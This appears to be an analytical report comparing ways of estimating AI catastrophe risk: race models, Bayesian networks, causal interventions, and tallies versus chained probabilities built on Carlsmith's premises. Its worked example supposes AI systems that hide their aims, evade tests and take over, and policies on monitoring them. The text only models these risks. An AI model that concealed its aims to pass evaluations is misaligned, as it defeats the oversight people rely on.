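A model's boxes and arrows can matter as much as its numbers, though the numbers get most of the discussion. In 2023 the health economist who had earlier simulated 5,000 versions of Carlsmith's argument tried changing its structure. A chain is used to estimate whether every step needed for a catastrophe will happen, but the economist thought it mattered which of several events happened first. In the new model, those events are AI getting out of control, other catastrophes, and researchers solving the alignment problem for good. The model draws the time each event takes at random, using answers from a survey, and repeats the simulation thousands of times.

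The estimated risk fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, although the probabilities for the steps toward catastrophe had hardly changed. In about a third of the simulated cases that the chain would have counted as AI catastrophes, something else happened first.

This result gives more reason to examine a model's structure than to believe the 6.7% figure. Survey respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated how likely AI was to disempower humanity. If so, the race model counts that solution twice. The model also assumes that alignment is solved all at once and that the danger then disappears, which the economist admitted was probably unrealistic. Other structural changes raise the estimate, such as giving each of many developers a separate chance of causing a catastrophe.

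*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., September 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed such problems. Researchers disagree about which kind of diagram suits which risk. Most current models describe a fixed situation, although attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other. Bayesian networks are awkward for modeling these reactions because their arrows cannot form loops. A modeler can get around this by making a separate copy of each node for every month or year, but then has to supply many more probabilities.

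Most models also treat their uncertain numbers as independent, which the workshop's organizers consider rarely justified. A model with five such numbers has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten has 45. Estimating all these correlations could introduce more error than it removes. Some participants doubted that detailed models were worth building while the data were so poor, since the detail can give a false impression of accuracy. The cruder rule did better in Graefe's election forecasts, which also had little data.

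Validation is harder still, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a model against. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model and seeing how much the answer changes when each input does. In the example of the AI system with hidden aims, raising the false alarm rate from 5% to 20% leaves the overall chance of a takeover at 1.3%, because a false alarm never involves a dangerous system. But the chance of a takeover after an alarm falls from 3% to 1.7%. Whether a developer needs to know the false alarm rate therefore depends on which of these probabilities the developer wants to estimate. Such checks can show which errors would matter, but not that the model is right.

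The participants largely agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. Jackson and colleagues think similar answers from models with different assumptions deserve more confidence. That is reasonable only if the assumptions really differ. Five models that all borrow Carlsmith's premises would agree because they share those premises, as would five arguments with a common premise.

### What an intervention would change

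People deciding what to do about AI need to know how the risk would change if people acted differently, and they can use a causal model to predict this. The modeler sets a node to the value an action would give it, deletes the arrows leading into that node, and recalculates every node that depends on it. Deleting the arrows is necessary because the action, rather than the usual causes, now determines the node's value. Pearl developed the do-calculus, a set of rules for such calculations.

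In the hidden-aims example, intervening on the alarm gives a very different result from observing it. If the developer sees an alarm, the chance of a takeover is 3%, because alarms mostly come from dangerous systems. Suppose instead that a regulator requires developers to treat every system as though it had set off an alarm. The alarm no longer depends on the system's aims, so the chance of hidden aims stays at 20%. The chance of a takeover is then 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.8%, which is lower than before the rule.

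The same model can compare other policies:

| Policy | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| No tests | 2.0% |
| Present tests, which catch 60% of systems with hidden aims | 1.3% |
| Tests that catch 90% | 0.9% |
| Present tests, but an alarm cuts the risk to 1% instead of 4% | 0.9% |
| Both improvements | 0.4% |

Better tests and a better response to alarms are equally useful alone, and each is more useful when the other is in place. Together they lower the risk by 0.90 percentage points, while their separate effects add up to 0.72. A tally could give a point to each policy, but it can't represent that good tests achieve little if nobody acts on the alarms.

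People can use such a table even if they disagree about the overall risk. Someone who thinks that only 2% rather than 20% of systems would hide their aims would divide every figure by ten but rank the policies in the same order. Jackson and colleagues think agreement about the order may matter more for decisions than accuracy about the total. But the order doesn't settle every decision. If better tests are expensive, someone with the lower estimate may reasonably decide that they aren't worth the money.

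The ranking also depends on the arrows being right. Suppose that passing the tests makes people trust a system more, so they give it more power and watch it less. That adds an arrow from a clean test result to the chance of a takeover. If a system with hidden aims that passes the tests now has a 20% chance of taking over, instead of the 10% it would have if nobody had tested it, the total with the present tests is

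0.2 × 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.0208

or about 2.1%. The tests would then slightly increase the risk, although they work exactly as well as before. Better tests would still help: at a 90% detection rate the risk would be 1.1%. A regulator who had left out that arrow would think that even mediocre tests were better than none.

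## The same judgments counted and multiplied

The studies described so far tested tallies and chained estimates on different questions, so they don't show how much the choice between the two methods matters. Carlsmith and his reviewers gave probabilities for his six premises, so we can compare the methods directly by counting the premises each person thought likely and multiplying that person's six probabilities. The counts and correlations below are this report's own calculations from the published probabilities.

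### Counting the premises

Ten people gave a number for all six premises. The table shows how many of those premises each person put at or above each of four cut-offs. It omits Soares, who used three stages instead of six; Wallace, who gave no figure for catastrophe; and the computer scientist, who gave none for alignment difficulty.

| Person | Overall estimate | 40% or more | 50% or more | 60% or more | 75% or more |
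|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 65% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Lifland | 30% | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Levinstein | 12% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Nanda | 9% | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Carlsmith | 5% | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 3.5% | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Software engineer | 2% | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Garfinkel | 0.4% | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rank correlation with the overall estimate | | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.59 |

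A rank correlation of 1 means the counts and the overall estimates put the ten people in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. With a cut-off of 50%, the correlation is 0.93. The only reversal involves Carlsmith, who has a lower count than Tarsney and the software engineer but a higher estimate. A proper tally would also subtract the premises below 50%, which would turn a count of 6 into +6 and Thorstad's 2 into −2 but leave the order unchanged.

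A figure of 0.93 looks impressive for a count that discards most of what the reviewers wrote down. But four people with estimates from 9% to 65% all score 6, and a government would probably treat a 65% risk very differently from a 9% one. Among the low scores, Thorstad is only one point below Garfinkel, whose estimate is about 20,000 times as high. Thorstad put two premises below 1%, which the count treats the same as 49%. If he had given both premises 49%, his stages would multiply to about 1.1% and his count would still be 2.

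The scores also depend on the cut-off. Moving it between 40% and 60% makes little difference to the correlation, but at 75% Thorstad scores higher than Nanda, even though Nanda's estimate is more than 400,000 times Thorstad's. Nanda gave five of the six premises probabilities between 50% and 70%, so a 75% cut-off excludes all five. With a 50% cut-off, excluding premises at exactly 50% changes the scores of six of the ten people.

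The two methods also use the same inputs, so some agreement is inevitable. Suppose all six answers were independent random numbers between 0 and 100%. If each stage scores 1 for an answer of at least 50% and 0 otherwise, its score has a correlation of 0.69 with the logarithm of its probability. Adding up the six stages leaves that correlation unchanged, so the count would have a correlation of 0.69 with the logarithm of the product even though the answers were meaningless.

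Birnbaum (1973) warned that the wrong formula can fit people's judgments well. In his hypothetical example, the data were perfectly additive, but a multiplicative formula fitted them very well, and a rank correlation would have made that formula look even better. A correlation of 0.93 is therefore poor evidence that adding premises is the right way to combine them. Nobody can compare the counts or the products with what happened, so the correlation measures how closely the two methods agree, not how accurate either is.

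The superforecasters who judged the same premises for Good Judgment provide a harder test. Twenty of them gave a figure for every premise before discussing the question as a group. For those 20, the rank correlation between the count at 50% and the product of the six figures is only 0.49. Seven of them put at least one premise at 1% or lower, which only Thorstad did among the ten people in the table. Two superforecasters both score 3, but one has a product of 0.8% and the other has a product of about 1 in 57 million, having given 100% to both incentives and alignment difficulty but 0.001% to high-impact failures.

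So a count can replace the product among people who differ mainly in how pessimistic they are about everything. It works much less well for people who think one particular step will almost certainly fail.

The count also depends on how someone divides the argument. Carlsmith's three-premise version gives almost the same probability as his six-premise version, but the tally falls from +2 (four premises at or above 50%, two below) to −1 (one above, two below).

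### How errors grow

The error in a chained estimate grows with the number of stages. If each stage is typically off by a factor of 1.5, the product of n stages is typically off by a factor of 1.5^(√n) when the errors are independent, and 1.5^n when every stage shares the same error.

| Number of stages | Typical error if independent | Error if shared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 3.4 |
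| 6 | factor of 2.7 | factor of 11 |
| 12 | factor of 4.1 | factor of 130 |

For Carlsmith's 5.1%, independent errors of this size would typically put the right answer between 2% and 14%. If all six figures were 1.5 times too high, the right answer would be about 0.5%. If they were all too low by the same factor, it would be 34%, with two of the premises capped at 100%. This range is close to the one Carlsmith got from his own low-end and high-end figures, about 1% to 40%. He noted that drawing each figure at random from a distribution narrowed the range somewhat but missed some of the correlations.

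A count can ignore small errors, but it isn't necessarily safer than a product because larger errors can change it a lot. If all six of Carlsmith's figures were off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, the product could be anywhere from 1.7% to 13%, but he would still put four premises at or above 50%. If they were off by a factor of 1.5, the count could change too. Dividing by 1.5 moves both 65% premises below the cut-off, and multiplying by 1.5 moves both 40% premises above it. His count could then be as low as 2 or as high as 6, which is the full range in the table, from Thorstad to Kokotajlo.

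A tally of separate considerations has other sources of error. Suppose someone lists 20 considerations and has an independent 10% chance of getting the sign of each one wrong. Every mistake moves the tally by two points, and the typical random error is

2 × √(20 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 2.7 points

If each consideration doubles or halves the odds, a difference of 2.7 points changes the odds by a factor of 6.4, which is closer to the factor of 11 than 2.7 points might seem. Once someone converts the score into a probability, errors in a tally multiply just as errors in a chain do.

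Duplicates make sign errors worse. Getting the sign wrong on a consideration that appears three times under different names moves the tally by six points, or a factor of 64. Ignoring strength causes a separate error that checking the list won't fix, because it remains even when every sign is right and nothing appears twice. If a consideration should divide the odds by 20 and the tally divides them by 2, the final odds are ten times too high.

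### An example with a known answer

Nobody knows the right answer for AI, so the two methods are easier to compare in an invented case where the answer is known. In this case, each of a large number of planets faces six possible steps toward a catastrophe. Each step has a true probability of either 90% or 10%, with equal chance and independently of the other steps. A forecaster judges each step "likely" or "unlikely" and is sometimes wrong. The tally is the number of steps judged likely. The chained estimate is the product of six numbers, 90% for each step judged likely and 10% for each step judged unlikely.

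In one version, a catastrophe requires all six steps, so the true risk is the product of their probabilities. In the other, the six items are factors that may be present or absent, and the harm is proportional to the number present. The table gives each method's validity across the planets. For the adjusted figures, the forecaster knows how often the judgments are wrong and moves each probability toward 50% accordingly.

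| Judgments that are wrong | All six required: tally | All six required: chain | All six required: chain, adjusted figures | Factors add up: tally | Factors add up: chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 40% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

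These figures are exact and need no simulation. If e is the share of wrong judgments, the tally's validity when the factors add up is 1 − 2e. The validity of the unadjusted chain when all six steps are required is

((0.41 − 0.32e)⁶ − 0.25⁶) / (0.41⁶ − 0.25⁶)

Here 0.41 is the average of 0.9² and 0.1². If the forecaster's figure were unrelated to the true one, that average would be 0.25.

When the factors combine by addition, the tally is more than twice as good as the chain at every level of noise. This version favors the tally because every factor matters equally. If one factor mattered five times as much as each of the others, both methods would lose about a quarter of their validity.

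When all six steps are required, the chain ranks the planets much better than the tally if the judgments are accurate, but its advantage shrinks quickly as errors increase. Once about one judgment in four is wrong, the tally ranks them better. A single mistake changes the product by a factor of nine but the tally by only one. Juslin, Nilsson and colleagues (2011) similarly argued that when people work from noisy information, such as a small sample, adding often gives answers as accurate as those from the rules of probability.

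But the forecaster can fix much of this by adjusting each probability for mistaken judgments before multiplying. If 20% of the judgments are wrong, a step that looks likely has a probability of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, and one that looks unlikely has 26%. Multiplying these adjusted figures is never worse than using the tally, though it is hardly better when the judgments are very noisy. The adjustment matters even more for the probabilities themselves. Once more than about 13% of the judgments are wrong, the unadjusted chain has a larger average squared error than giving every planet the overall average of 1.6%.

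The ten people in the first table gave 60 premise probabilities, 14 of them below 50%. On every premise, the majority was at or above 50%. If each premise has one correct probability given the available evidence, people on opposite sides of 50% can't both be right, so at least 14 answers (23%) were on the wrong side, and more if the majority was wrong about any premise. The comparison with the planets is loose, since the reviewers could give any probability, but it suggests that their judgments about AI are close to the level of noise at which multiplying unadjusted figures stops being better than counting.

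Nobody knows how far to adjust figures about AI. On the planets, half of all steps are likely, so 50% is the right figure to move toward, but there is no such average for steps toward an AI catastrophe. If all six steps are in fact very likely, moving each estimate toward 50% produces the same low answers as the overcautious estimates Yudkowsky complained about.

### Adding probabilities is not the same as counting

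The size of the probabilities can matter as much as whether all the steps are required. Juslin, Lindskog and Mayerhofer (2015), in *Is there something special with probabilities?*, studied a production line with four independent steps, each of which might introduce an error. If the risks are 5%, 2%, 0% and 1%, adding them gives an 8% chance of a faulty product, while the exact answer is 7.8%. In 10,000 simulated lines with risks of up to 25% per step, the sum of the four risks correlated 0.99 with the true chance of at least one error. The sum was too high when the total risk was large, but taking about three quarters of it gave estimates within four percentage points of the truth on average.

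Someone who thinks AI catastrophe has several separate routes, each with a small probability, can add the probabilities with little error, as long as the routes are independent or rarely occur together. The same arithmetic applies to a chain in which every stage has a probability of at least 75%. But the probabilities in the reviewers' chains range from 0.1% to 98%, which is too wide a range for a sum to approximate a product.

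Adding worked because it kept the size of each risk, so its success does not support tallies, which discard that information. No step in the simulated lines had a risk above 25%, so counting the steps with a risk of at least 50% would give all 10,000 lines the same score of zero.

In the experiments, Juslin and colleagues asked people to estimate the final risk. The participants seemed to understand roughly how the risks should combine, but they added or averaged instead of multiplying in all but the simplest cases. Someone who judges the overall risk from six premises intuitively may be doing the same. The average of Carlsmith's six probabilities is 64%, while their product is 5%. When most of the premises seem plausible, an intuitive estimate could easily be too close to the average. Multiplying the probabilities on paper takes a minute and avoids this mistake.

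### Using both methods

Someone who has already given six probabilities can easily count how many are at or above 50% as well as multiply them. Comparing the two results is most useful when they look inconsistent, because the comparison can then show which premise to examine. The software engineer put five of the six premises at or above 50%, yet estimated the risk at only 2%, because the engineer gave high-impact failures a probability of 10%. If that figure were 50%, the engineer's estimate would be 11%, about the same as Levinstein's. Tarsney also put five premises at or above 50% and reached a low estimate, but no single premise explains it. Four of Tarsney's figures are between 40% and 55%, so learning more about any one of them would change the total much less.

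Agreement between the count and the product isn't a reason for more confidence, since both come from the same six answers. A tally of other considerations, made before estimating the chain, would be a better check. It could include evidence outside the premises, such as how often past predictions of disaster came true.

The probability that tally implies depends on the starting odds and how much each consideration multiplies them. With a tally of +5 and starting odds of 1 to 99, the probability is 24% if each consideration doubles the odds. If each one multiplies them by 1.5, it is 7%, close to a chained estimate of 5%. Someone who has seen the chained estimate can choose a multiplier that makes the two methods agree, so they should write down the starting odds and the multiplier before seeing it.

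Participants in the workshop described in *A Model Based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommended a version of this. They thought the model should give equal weight to Carlsmith's chain and to outside estimates, such as those based on market interest rates. The default setting gave the outside estimates less weight. They also thought his chain leaned toward optimism because it made catastrophe depend on many conditions, but that a chain making survival depend on many conditions would lean too far toward pessimism. They wanted a balance between the two.

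Averaging the two estimates makes sense if they have different weaknesses, but less so if one comes from the wrong kind of model for the question. If a person has strong evidence that one necessary step is impossible, the tally should have no influence.

How people will use the answer also matters. Dawes defended correlation as a measure of success by arguing that most social choices are comparative. A department, for example, has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants. A tally is often good enough for such comparisons, but not for deciding whether the risk is large enough to justify halting AI development everywhere.

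The table lists the conditions that favor each method, based on evidence from other fields and the calculations above. Every row is an inference when applied to AI catastrophe.

| Condition | Method it favors |
|---|---|
| Many past outcomes, and far more cases than predictors | A proper linear model, with fitted weights |
| No past outcomes; considerations are evidence with known signs and similar strength | A tally |
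| One consideration is much stronger than the rest | A sum of log-odds, with a separate strength for each item |
| The outcome needs every step | A chained estimate |
| Any of several unlikely routes is enough | A sum of the routes' probabilities, less any overlap |
| Items share evidence or a common cause | A Bayesian network, or a separate chain for each rival view and an average of the results |
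| Judgments are very noisy and the aim is to rank cases | A tally, or a chain with less extreme figures |
| The decision depends on how large the risk is | A chained estimate or a network, with a range |
| People must choose between interventions | A causal model that includes the effects of each intervention |
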